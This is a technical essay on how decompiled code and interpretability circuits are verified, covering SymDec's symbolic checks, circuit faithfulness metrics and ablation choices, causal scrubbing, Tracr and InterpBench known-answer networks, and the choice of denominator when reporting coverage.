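SymDec starts from Ghidra's output. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, edits the code until it compiles and passes ten fixed tests. SymDec then symbolically executes the original binary and the recompiled candidate separately, since their branches may differ. For each pair of paths, one from each program, it uses a solver to look for an input that leads down both paths but produces different outputs. The outputs include the return value and anything the function writes into memory the caller passed to it.

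If the solver finds such an input, SymDec runs both programs on it to confirm the difference, because the symbolic model is an approximation and may show a difference that the programs don't have. SymDec then gives any confirmed difference to the language model as an example of what to fix. It repeats the tests and the symbolic comparison after every edit, so that no version is accepted based on an earlier version's results.

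Hu and colleagues tested SymDec on 120 functions, half from ExeBench and half from DecompileBench. They compiled each function for two types of processor at four optimization levels, which gave 960 tasks. Ghidra's raw output compiled for 10.8% of the DecompileBench tasks, far below the 41.3% that Gao and colleagues reported. The two studies used different selections of functions. Gao and colleagues also corrected common errors automatically before compiling, which probably explains part of the gap.

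To find out what the ten tests missed, Hu and colleagues took the first version in each repair run that passed all ten. The symbolic comparison found confirmed differences in 4.5% of these versions. Fuzzing, which runs the programs on many automatically varied inputs, found differences in 2.4%. Both figures are minimums, since either method could have missed differences.

The evidence that symbolic feedback leads to better repairs is weaker. When the language model had one attempt to fix a version that compiled but failed at least one test, it succeeded 93.3% of the time with symbolic feedback and 90.1% with test results alone. These are averages over three trials that varied by about two percentage points, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

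### SymDec's five verdicts

After the repairs, 97.2% of the tasks had a version that passed all ten tests. The language model saw the test results and kept editing until the code passed or the budget ran out, which makes this figure less impressive. SymDec then gives each passing version one of five verdicts, which the table shows as shares of all tasks.

| Verdict | Meaning | DecompileBench | ExeBench |
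|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | The comparison finished and found nothing | 50.2% | 62.7% |
| Partial | Part of the comparison finished and found nothing | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Confirmed difference | Both programs ran on the same input and gave different outputs | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Timeout | The analysis ran out of time | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| Other | Any remaining outcome | 1.8% | 2.8% |

In 56.5% of the 960 tasks, the decompiled code passed every test and the symbolic comparison returned a verdict of no difference. In about 41%, the code passed every test but the comparison did not return that verdict. It confirmed a difference in very few of these tasks and did not finish in nearly all the others.

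A verdict of no difference does not prove equivalence. SymDec searches only the inputs its model can represent, with buffers of limited size and simplified versions of outside functions. It compares return values and the memory the caller passed in, so a candidate could return the right number, fail to update a global counter, and still get this verdict. Functions that depend on files or multiple threads would need a more complete model. The verdict is still much stronger evidence than ten passed tests, because the search covers all the modelled inputs that follow each path it found.

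A confirmed difference is more conclusive, because one input on which the programs disagree proves that they aren't equivalent, and anyone can run both programs on it to check. Hu and colleagues point out that such an input may never occur in normal use, so the difference might not matter in practice, but the reader can judge that from the input.

### Keeping unresolved cases separate

SymDec's separate categories for partial results and timeouts are the practice most worth copying. If Hu and colleagues had reported a single figure for correctness, it would have been about 96% counting every passing version without a confirmed difference as correct, or 56.5% counting only completed comparisons. Either figure would have been easy to defend, but readers could not have learned from it that the analysis left about two-fifths of the tasks unresolved.

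Leaving out the unresolved cases would be worse, because the resolved cases are not a fair sample of them. Among comparisons that either confirmed a difference or finished without finding one, more than 98% found none. But functions time out because they have many paths or difficult arithmetic, and decompilers may well make more mistakes on those functions. For example, about a fifth of the functions in SymDec's evaluation use floating-point numbers, and code that mixes floating-point arithmetic with bitwise operations can stall the solver.

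A confirmed difference calls for a repair, while a timeout calls for more computing time, a better solver or a person to read the code. If a report labels both "not verified", the reader can't tell which is needed.

Researchers who test explanations of neural networks can also report successes, failures and untested cases separately. Suppose a researcher has 200 prompts for testing an explanation. The explanation correctly predicts the model's behavior on 150 and fails on 10, and the other 40 are too long for the researcher's hardware. The success rate is 75% if the 40 count as failures, 94% if the researcher drops them and 95% if they count as successes. Reporting all three counts takes no more work than choosing one of these percentages, and it lets readers see that the long prompts remain untested.

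## Testing whether a circuit behaves like the model

Researchers test a circuit much as they test a decompiled function, by running it and comparing the results with the original's. But DecompileBench leaves the rest of the program unchanged, whereas a circuit test ablates the rest of the model, and the circuit's score depends partly on the ablation method.

### How to score a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from "John", and a group called *name movers* copies the remaining name to the output.

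Scoring the circuit took five steps:

1. Choose prompts. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.
2. Choose an output measure. They used the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". The full model averaged 3.56.
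3. Choose an ablation. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. These averages carry no information about which name is repeated, but they still carry the information that a name should come next.
4. Run the model on the prompts with this ablation in place.
5. Compare the two results. The circuit's average was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it recovered 87% of the logit difference.

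Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so the 87% measures the 26 heads working together with all the perceptrons. GPT-2 small can't do the task if every perceptron after the first layer is removed.

Newer studies usually subtract a baseline as well. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use this formula, known as normalized faithfulness:

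```
faithfulness = (circuit on clean prompt − model on corrupted prompt)
             / (model on clean prompt − model on corrupted prompt)
```

The clean prompt is the one under study, and the corrupted prompt is a near copy with a different correct answer. Outside the circuit, the corrupted prompt's activations replace the clean prompt's. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same effect on the output as the full model, and 0 means that it has no effect. A score above 1 means that the circuit has a larger effect than the full model, and a score below 0 means that it pushes the output towards the wrong answer.

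### Errors that cancel in the average

Because scores can fall on both sides of 1, a circuit can be wrong on every prompt and still have a perfect average. Here are two prompts for which the corrupted versions give a logit difference of zero:

| | Model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 3 | 150% |
| Average of the two percentages | | | 100% |
| Percentage calculated from the averages | 3 | 2.5 | 83% |

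The circuit misses by half of the model's effect on each prompt, but the errors cancel, so the mean is 100%. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 83% for the same four measurements. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the order of averaging and dividing matters for the indirect-object circuit too. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences first, and averaging the percentages instead gives a substantially higher score. On a few individual prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's effect. Miller and colleagues consider this spread a real defect, since the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

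Wu and colleagues disagree about the extreme scores. Suppose that on a third prompt the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.5. The circuit has recovered 5,000% of the model's logit difference, although its error of 0.49 is smaller than its errors on the other two prompts. In their experiments, the worst scores came mostly from prompts where the model's effect was close to zero, and the absolute errors on those prompts tended to be small. On one of these prompts, a circuit with 31 connections scored within 0.27 of a perfect 1, while a larger circuit's score missed 1 by about 80.

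This explains the outliers but probably not the rest of the spread. Miller and colleagues found that even in the middle half of the prompts, which excludes the outliers, scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A tester can separate the two effects by reporting the absolute error on each prompt next to the percentage.

Another way to prevent cancellation is to use a measure that can't overshoot. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, scores circuits by their KL divergence from the full model's predictions:

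```
f = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(model with every connection cut)
```

KL divergence is never negative, so an error in either direction lowers the score and no circuit can score above 1. The average score can still be high even if the circuit fails completely on a few prompts.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues found by accident that a faithfulness test can miss part of a mechanism. They knocked out all the name movers at once, which should have ruined the circuit's performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over. A circuit that omitted those backups could still be perfectly faithful.

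They illustrate the problem with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough to do the task. Each circuit is faithful by itself, but an explanation that contains only one misses half of what the model does. Their *completeness* test therefore removes the same set of components, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compares the average logit difference, F, of what is left.

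```
incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|
```

This difference should be small for every K. If a researcher has found only the first of the two parallel circuits and K is that circuit, removing K leaves nothing of the explanation but doesn't change the model's behavior, so the difference is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. Then they ran a greedy search, which picked one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. Random testing had suggested that the circuit was complete, much as ten fixed tests suggested that many of SymDec's candidates were correct.

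They also scored a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the *negative name movers*, which push against the right answer. Its average score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. Ranking the two by faithfulness would therefore favor the smaller circuit, even though random knockouts easily showed it to be less complete. The greedy search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

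*Minimality* checks for components that don't belong. A backup head may look useless as long as the main heads are working, so the test allows the researcher to remove some other set K first and then asks what difference the component v makes:

```
minimality of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|
```

Every head in the circuit passed, but the test was lenient. The researchers chose a suitable K for each head, and some heads changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

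Later work added simpler controls. Khadka removes the circuit from the full model, which should destroy the behavior, and scores a random circuit of the same size, which should fail. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses statistical tests to check whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. It applies these tests to six published circuits.

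### Causal scrubbing

These tests all check whether the circuit contains the right components. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method Redwood Research published in 2022, tests a more detailed claim about what each component represents.

Suppose a small network takes three numbers. A researcher believes that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, that component B does the same for the second, that the output depends on whether either check succeeds, and that the third number doesn't matter. If this is right, the network should give much the same output when the researcher replaces A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Anything the researcher considers unimportant can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the hypothesis allows, using randomly chosen inputs and working back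 from the output. A larger drop in performance means that the hypothesis has missed more.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The first part of the hypothesis specified which heads matter and what they check, and the other two described how those heads get their information.

| Parts tested | Performance recovered |
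|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements and so have more chances to fail. A researcher can therefore raise the score by claiming less, so a vague hypothesis that scores 88% isn't necessarily better than a detailed one that scores 72%. In a second experiment, on heads that continue repeated text, the first hypothesis recovered 35% and a revised one recovered 86%. The revisions mostly let information through additional pathways.

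Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, a hypothesis based on the wrong one will pass. An incomplete hypothesis can also look complete if it leaves out both components that support the right answer and components that work against it, such as the negative name movers, because the omissions offset each other.

A few months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote in a comment that they no longer knew what the percentages meant. They would have found 95% convincing, but with much lower scores they couldn't say whether an explanation was mostly right or basically useless. They suggested judging explanations by whether people can use them, for example to construct inputs that fool the model. Redwood Research later gave up this line of work, partly because of these results.

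### The ablation is part of the claim

The usual replacements for a signal are zero, its average, and its value on another prompt. Redwood Research prefers the last, called *resampling*. The model actually produces these activations, whereas zeros and averages may be unlike anything it normally processes.

The choice of ablation also changes what the circuit has to do. In the indirect-object task, mean ablation keeps the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that lead the model to output a name. Miller and colleagues point out that neither ablation is simply correct, because they test the circuit on different tasks.

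Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. The methods differed in the replacement value, in whether they ablated components or single connections, and in whether they did so at every word or only at certain positions. Wang and colleagues specified the indirect-object circuit as a set of connections at certain positions, so the natural test is to ablate all the other connections. With mean ablation, this gave a median score well over 100%, compared with the published 87%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that most studies still use a weaker test, which leaves all of a chosen component's outgoing connections in place. The circuit's score can then include the effects of connections that the researcher never identified.

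### Higher scores for worse circuits

If the score depends on the ablation, it could also favor the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this happens. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and gave each circuit two scores:

```
F(S) = − average over x in V of KL( p_M(x) ‖ p_S,a(x) )

Q(S) = average over x in T of (answers that match the model's / answers scored)
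```

F is the faithfulness of circuit S under ablation a, measured on V, a set of 100 prompts. The model predicts the probabilities p_M, and the ablated circuit predicts p_S,a. Q measures behavior on T, a separate set of 100 prompts. It is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model, including the model's mistakes. Q is always computed with the circuit under resampling, whatever ablation F uses. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

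Geng and colleagues first made their own circuits to rule out a search method as the cause of any errors. They took published circuits for four tasks, removed anywhere from one component to 75% of them, and added the same number from elsewhere in the model. They did the same with ten small networks whose mechanisms are known. The table shows the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits for the four tasks.

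| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes phrases such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year. Q here is the share of completions that give a later year, rather than agreement with the model. Zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the pairs of circuits, about as many as chance would. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q. On the indirect-object task, however, mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation.

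They then compared circuits from four automated discovery methods. ACDC removes connections and checks the effect, EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effects from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. When both scores used resampling, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

Most of these errors were small. The circuit with the higher faithfulness was worse by one to two percentage points on average, and with 100 test prompts, one point is one prompt. Some of the reversals could therefore be chance differences in Q. Others may arise because F and Q measure different things. For example, if the model gives "Mary" a probability of 95% and a circuit gives it 51%, the answers match but the probabilities are far apart. The large losses under zero ablation are harder to explain in these ways.

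Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to *context distortion*, in which the circuit's components receive inputs they would never get in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts. Without changing the circuits, they replaced some of the ablated signals with those the intact model produces on the same prompt. In 96 pairs, this gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. In 60 of them, restoring very little was enough, typically the incoming connections of one component.

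This is good evidence that the altered surroundings contribute to the errors. But the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, and the figure of 96 would be weaker evidence if a similar search could overturn correct rankings just as easily. Geng and colleagues also warn that restored signals may supply information the circuit wouldn't compute on its own, so the procedure can help diagnose errors but doesn't provide a better score.

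Q has the same weakness as F because it also comes from running a circuit in an ablated model. "Worse" here therefore means worse under resampling. When zero ablation and Q disagree about a pair, the two ablations favor different circuits, but the disagreement doesn't show which circuit is closer to what the model does. This objection applies less to the errors under resampling, because F and Q then use the same ablation.

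### Different prompts, different circuits

The choice of prompts affects which circuit a researcher finds and how it scores. Wu and colleagues drew several samples of 1,000 prompts from the same larger set and ran circuit discovery on each. The circuits found with EAP-IG had noticeably different connections from sample to sample. Their own method, CEAP, weights the gradients differently, and its circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

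Better estimates don't help when the wording changes. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects across several sentence templates. The circuits for different templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. In one case, they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model shifted towards singular ones. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a single circuit for a whole task, because nobody can test every way of phrasing it.

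However, low overlap between circuits is weaker evidence than it seems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work in which moderate overlap between two circuits didn't predict how faithful they were. The direct test is to score a circuit on wordings it wasn't found on, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does. One circuit for the indirect-object task, found with EAP on sentences about two people, scored −0.62 on sentences that mentioned three. But it had scored only 0.07 on sentences about two people, so it had little success to carry over to the new wording.

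### A part tested in an altered machine

A circuit test is like running one function while every other function in the program returns values saved from a different run. If the result is wrong, the cause may be an error in the function or saved values that don't fit together. Testing a decompiled function avoids this problem because the rest of the program can run normally.

An interpretability researcher could also replace only the part under study with what the explanation predicts and leave the rest of the model intact. Researchers measure the effect of an autoencoder's errors on the loss this way. But a network may compensate for a bad replacement, as GPT-2 small did when it lost its name movers and the logit difference hardly changed. An ordinary program seldom has a backup function that takes over when the first one breaks. It is worth running both tests, because leaving the rest of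 the model intact may hide an error in the explanation, while ablating it may make a correct circuit fail.

### What a tester can do

The easiest improvement is to repeat the test with several ablations and publish all the scores. If one circuit scores better than another under zero, mean and resampling ablation, the ranking at least doesn't depend on which of the three was used. Changing only the output measure is a weaker safeguard. Geng and colleagues also scored their circuits by logit difference and by difference in probability. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the four language-model tasks, the circuit with the lower Q scored better on all three measures.

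Testers should also publish the result for each prompt, or at least the spread and the worst cases, and break the results down by template. For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues found consistently higher scores when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second, a difference that is lost in the overall average.

Random prompts and random knockouts find the easy failures, but finding others takes a deliberate search, like the greedy search Wang and colleagues used. They also used the circuit to predict where the model itself would fail. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse the model. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra sentence about John, the control, did not have this effect. The prediction was right,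 but some heads also attended to the second "Mary", behavior the original analysis hadn't covered. A thorough tester would run the circuit on these prompts too and check whether it makes the same mistakes as the model.

A solver can search all of a program's inputs within a modelled range at once, and a similar approach is possible for circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses methods from neural network verification to find circuits with proven guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values. Each guarantee covers every point in the stated range, including those a sample would miss, but nothing outside it.

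Finally, some prompts will give no clear answer, and they need a verdict of their own, as SymDec's timeouts did. Before running the test, the tester can fix a tolerance, such as a logit difference within 0.5 of the model's, and then sort the prompts like this:

| Result on a prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Within the tolerance under every ablation | Match |
| Outside the tolerance under every ablation | Mismatch |
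| Within it under some ablations only | Depends on the ablation |
| The model itself shows almost no effect | Nothing to reproduce |
| The run didn't finish | Untested |

The tester can use the third verdict to decide where to look next. If a circuit matches the model under mean ablation but not under zero ablation, it probably depends on a signal that is constant across the prompts. The tester can identify that signal by restoring the intact model's signals one group at a time, and then decide whether the component that sends it belongs in the circuit.

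## Checking methods on networks whose program is known

Decompiler researchers can check a tool's output against the source code they compiled. A language model trained on text has no source code to compare against, but researchers can build small networks whose program they know. On these networks, they can check whether an interpretability method finds the right mechanism, as well as whether its explanation reproduces the outputs.

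### RASP and Tracr

RASP, which Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A RASP program starts from two lists, the tokens in the input and their positions. This one calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x  = map(tokens, 1 if token == "x" else 0)
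prevs = select(indices, indices, key <= query)
share = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

`map` applies a function to each position separately, as a perceptron does. `select` sets which positions each position draws on, like an attention pattern. Here, each one draws on itself and all earlier positions. `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head does. For the input "xaxb", `is_x` is 1, 0, 1, 0 and `share` is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

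Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It encodes each `select` in attention matrices and turns functions with a limited number of possible inputs into lookup tables, according to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024). The compiled network runs the program by construction, so Lindner and colleagues argued that researchers can use compiled networks to check other tools' explanations, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) recounts. TracrBench, a ready-made collection, has 121 programs written by GPT-4, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

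### A decompiler for compiled networks

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer to turn the weights Tracr produces back into RASP. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one. Their decompiler reads the weight matrices and writes the program piece by piece. They tested it on 1,000 other programs.

The abstract reports over 30% exact reproductions and over 70% functionally equivalent programs, but these figures come from different tests. In one, the decompiler was given the correct program up to each piece it predicted, while in the other it had to continue from its own earlier output.

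| | Given the correct program so far | Given its own output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Equivalent to the original | 41% | 73% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |

Anyone using a decompiler lacks the correct program, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. Of the 1,000 programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly and wrote another 47% differently but with the same behavior. Another 18% compiled but did something else. These are a hidden remainder, because a user can't tell from a valid program alone that it is the wrong one. The last 9% didn't compile, so a user would notice the failure.

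The 47% are harder to judge, because two programs can behave the same but work differently. In one example, the original and decompiled programs apply different functions to a count. One takes the absolute value and the other replaces negative numbers with zero. Both give the same result, because a count is never negative. The network may not even distinguish the two functions, because a lookup table covering only the possible counts would be the same for both. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that different programs can compile to the same weights, in which case either program is a correct answer.

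Other programs in this group may reach the same result in a different way. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by recompiling each decompiled program with Tracr and comparing the new weights with the old ones. This would be equivalent to checking for identical bytes, but Thurnherr and Riesen don't report such a check.

The 73% also needs a baseline. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were exact duplicates. A decompiler that had learned which functions are common could therefore get some programs right without reading the weights. Giving it the weights of a different program would show how many it gets right this way. Abualazm and colleagues ran this kind of test with machine code.

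Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and that a person can need several minutes to work out what even one of these short programs does. They also discarded programs that Tracr couldn't compile or compiled too slowly, so the results don't cover those.

### Making known networks more realistic

Tracr's networks look very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of these networks' weights and activations are zero, and that they never store several features in the same neurons. *InterpBench* therefore provides 86 "semi-synthetic" networks, trained in the usual way but pushed towards a known program. The program comes from Tracr for 85 of them, and the other uses a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit.

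To train the new network, the researchers assign each step of the program to a component of the network, such as an attention head. They then run the program and the network on one input, but replace the result of a step (such as checking whether a token is "x") and the activation of its assigned component with those from another input. They penalize the network if its output differs from the program's.

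An earlier version of this method stopped there, so a network could pass even if its unassigned components also depended on the input. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network adds the outputs of three components. The assigned component computes 3x + 2, and the other two compute x and −x. The network's answers are right, and swapping the assigned component has exactly the expected effect, because the other two outputs cancel. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the unassigned components, one at a time, and penalize any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation example.

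Researchers can then count how many of the assigned components a circuit discovery method finds and how many others it wrongly includes. On the main networks, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier work had not settled which of the two was better. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly. Geng and colleagues also used InterpBench networks in their study of misranked circuits.

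The answer key identifies which head or perceptron carries out a step, but not how the component does so internally. Components with no assigned step may become active on inputs unlike the training data, and they can add a constant to the output. Zero ablation would remove that constant, which could make a correct circuit fail.

### Decompiling trained transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small transformers that they had trained normally, without pushing them towards any program. They first rewrote each whole model as a program in D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP, and then cut the program down.

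The rewriting relies on multiplying out sums. At the input, the model adds a vector for the token to a vector for its position. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying these sums together, with learned weights W in between:

```
score = (token1 + pos1) W (token2 + pos2)
      = token1 W token2 + token1 W pos2 + pos1 W token2 + pos1 W pos2
```

Each of the four terms becomes one `select` line. The head's output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions. A perceptron doesn't split this way, so it becomes a line that takes all the variables computed so far. The next layer works on all these variables, and the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. A model with one layer and one head gives 13 lines, and one with four layers of four heads each gives 16,201,616. The long program reproduces the model's behavior exactly, but it is too long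 for anyone to read.

Even this exactness depends on an assumption about *layer normalization*, the step in which transformers rescale the activations at each position by dividing them by their standard deviation. The divisor changes with the input, so the sums can't be multiplied out. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor with negligible effect on the model's behavior, and they train one constant for each normalization step to use on all inputs. This is a much stronger assumption than the one in *Circuit Tracing*, where the attribution graphs freeze the divisors separately for each prompt.

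Huang and colleagues shorten the program by attaching a gate to every connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. Training penalizes both open gates and any change in the model's predictions, so gates on connections that matter little tend to close. They do this in three stages, from whole components to individual terms, so they never have to write out the full program. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and perceptrons with simple operations from a library, such as "select the previous position".

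For a model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the result has three lines. This version omits a setting that excludes the markers around the string:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line selects nothing in particular, so it computes each character's share of the input. The second uses that share as the character's score, so the most frequent character gets the highest score. The method found this program in both a one-layer model and the four-layer model with 16 million lines.

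### How closely the programs match

Huang and colleagues compare program and model by *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the two make the same prediction at every scored position. This is strict for long outputs, because one different token makes the whole input count as a failure. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and compared them with the programs on inputs of up to 150. They count a match accuracy of at least 90% as success, a threshold they chose by common sense, and keep the shortest program that reaches it.

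There were 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, copying and addition, and 17 formal-language tasks, in which the model has to determine which symbols may come next. For each task, the table covers the model that performed best on long inputs.

| Result | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Short program found | 8 | 9 |
| No program found, although the model handles long inputs | 0 | 5 |
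| No program found, and the model does worse on long inputs | 3 | 3 |

The 17 successful programs also leave some of their models' behavior unexplained. The threshold allows a program to differ from its model on a tenth of inputs, and the final sorting program differs on that many. The researchers apply the threshold after pruning, and two programs fell below it when library operations replaced the learned ones. The program that counts upwards ended up matching its model on 86% of inputs, and the one that finds the majority in each of three interleaved strings of bits matched on 80%. For both tasks, a program from a different model stayed above 90%.

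The interleaved task also shows how much program length can depend on the model. The program for one model has 20 lines and contains 12 matrices that no library operation could replace. The program for the other has seven lines and matched that model on 97% of inputs. The unreplaced matrices are a remainder whose location is visible in the program. Huang and colleagues print them as heatmaps and interpret many of them by eye.

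A program can also be more accurate than the model it explains. The three-line program found the most frequent character on essentially every input, while the one-layer model it came from was wrong on 1.6% of the longest inputs. A reader who relied on the program would miss those mistakes. The last simplification step may add to this problem in other programs, because it adjusts the remaining matrices using the task's correct answers instead of the model's predictions, though it stops if the program's match with the model drops too far.

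### The tasks without a program

Huang and colleagues list every failure by name, which makes the unexplained remainder useful to other researchers. The three failures on algorithmic tasks are binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity (deciding whether the number of ones is even). None of the three models handled long inputs well. Huang and colleagues take this as support for a theory that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs.

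The five formal languages in the second row don't fit this pattern, since the models handled long inputs almost perfectly. In all five cases, no constant could replace layer normalization. The method failed on one of these languages, correctly nested parentheses at most three deep, but succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. Its four-line program for depth four allows another opening parenthesis as long as fewer than four are open. Changing that limit to three would give a program for the failed case, so a short program for the task exists. The model may compute the answer in some other way, or it may implement a simple program that the method failed to extract.

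Another failure may have a theoretical explanation, because earlier work predicts that a related RASP dialect can't express the language involved, which consists of strings of 0, 1 and 2 whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Reporting only the success rate of 17 out of 28 would have hidden the difference between these two cases.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the long inputs were the problem. They took six models that were nearly perfect on up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs, and used the method to match them only on the short ones. Constants could then replace layer normalization in three of the models, but the match stayed close to zero in the other three. A researcher could claim to explain the first three models on short inputs, but that explanation wouldn't cover why they fail on long ones.

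### Whether the results carry over

The obvious objection to known-answer tests is that the networks are too easy, so a method could find every component in one and still fail on a language model. Most of the weights in Tracr's networks are zero. InterpBench's networks are more realistic, but each performs a single task and, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, has too few features to pose the problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve.

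The RASP results strengthen this objection. Even among small transformers trained on one task each, the method mostly failed on those that didn't generalize to long inputs. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program, given the variety of text it learns from, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Copying is a plausible example, because language models contain attention heads that work much like one of the decompiled copying programs.

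A good score on known networks is therefore weak evidence about language models, but a bad score is more informative. If a method misses components in a network that does only one thing, its users need a reason to expect better results on a network that does thousands. One possible reason is that the method depends on gradients and fails on Tracr's weights because they are so unusual. Trying it on InterpBench's version of the same program, which has more normal weights, would help show whether the weights are to blame.

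It also helps to test a method on increasingly difficult networks and publish the score for each. Decompiler researchers already do this with optimization levels. For interpretability, the steps could be a Tracr network, its semi-synthetic counterpart, and a semi-synthetic network trained on several programs at once. If the method loses accuracy between the first two, its Tracr score overstates its accuracy even on small networks trained on a single task.

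## Calculating coverage and choosing its denominator

Huang and colleagues found short programs for 17 of 28 tasks, a success rate of 61%. Leaving out the six failures whose models did worse on long inputs would have raised the rate to 77% with no change to the method. The choice of which cases to count also affects every figure for *coverage*, a word researchers use for three different things.

*Test coverage* is the share of a program's code that the tests run. *Case coverage* is the share of cases a method can handle at all, such as the functions a decompiler turns into code that compiles. *Explanatory coverage* is the share of a system's behavior that an explanation accounts for. Suppose a decompiler produces code that compiles for 60 of 100 functions, the tests run 90% of the lines in those 60, and 45 of them behave like the originals. Test coverage is 90% and case coverage is 60%. The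 functions that behave correctly make up 45% of the whole set, or 75% of those that compiled. Someone who reads only "90% coverage" could conclude that a tenth of the program is unexplained.

### Cases that drop out

DecompileBench, which puts recompiled functions back into real programs, counts a function that doesn't compile as a failure. Dividing instead by only the functions that did compile makes optimization's effect on Hex-Rays look very different. The first two rows below come from Gao and colleagues, and the third is the second divided by the first.

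| Hex-Rays | No optimization | O3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiled, out of all functions | 70.6% | 51.3% |
| Equivalent, out of all functions | 52.3% | 36.1% |
| Equivalent, out of those that recompiled | 74.1% | 70.4% |

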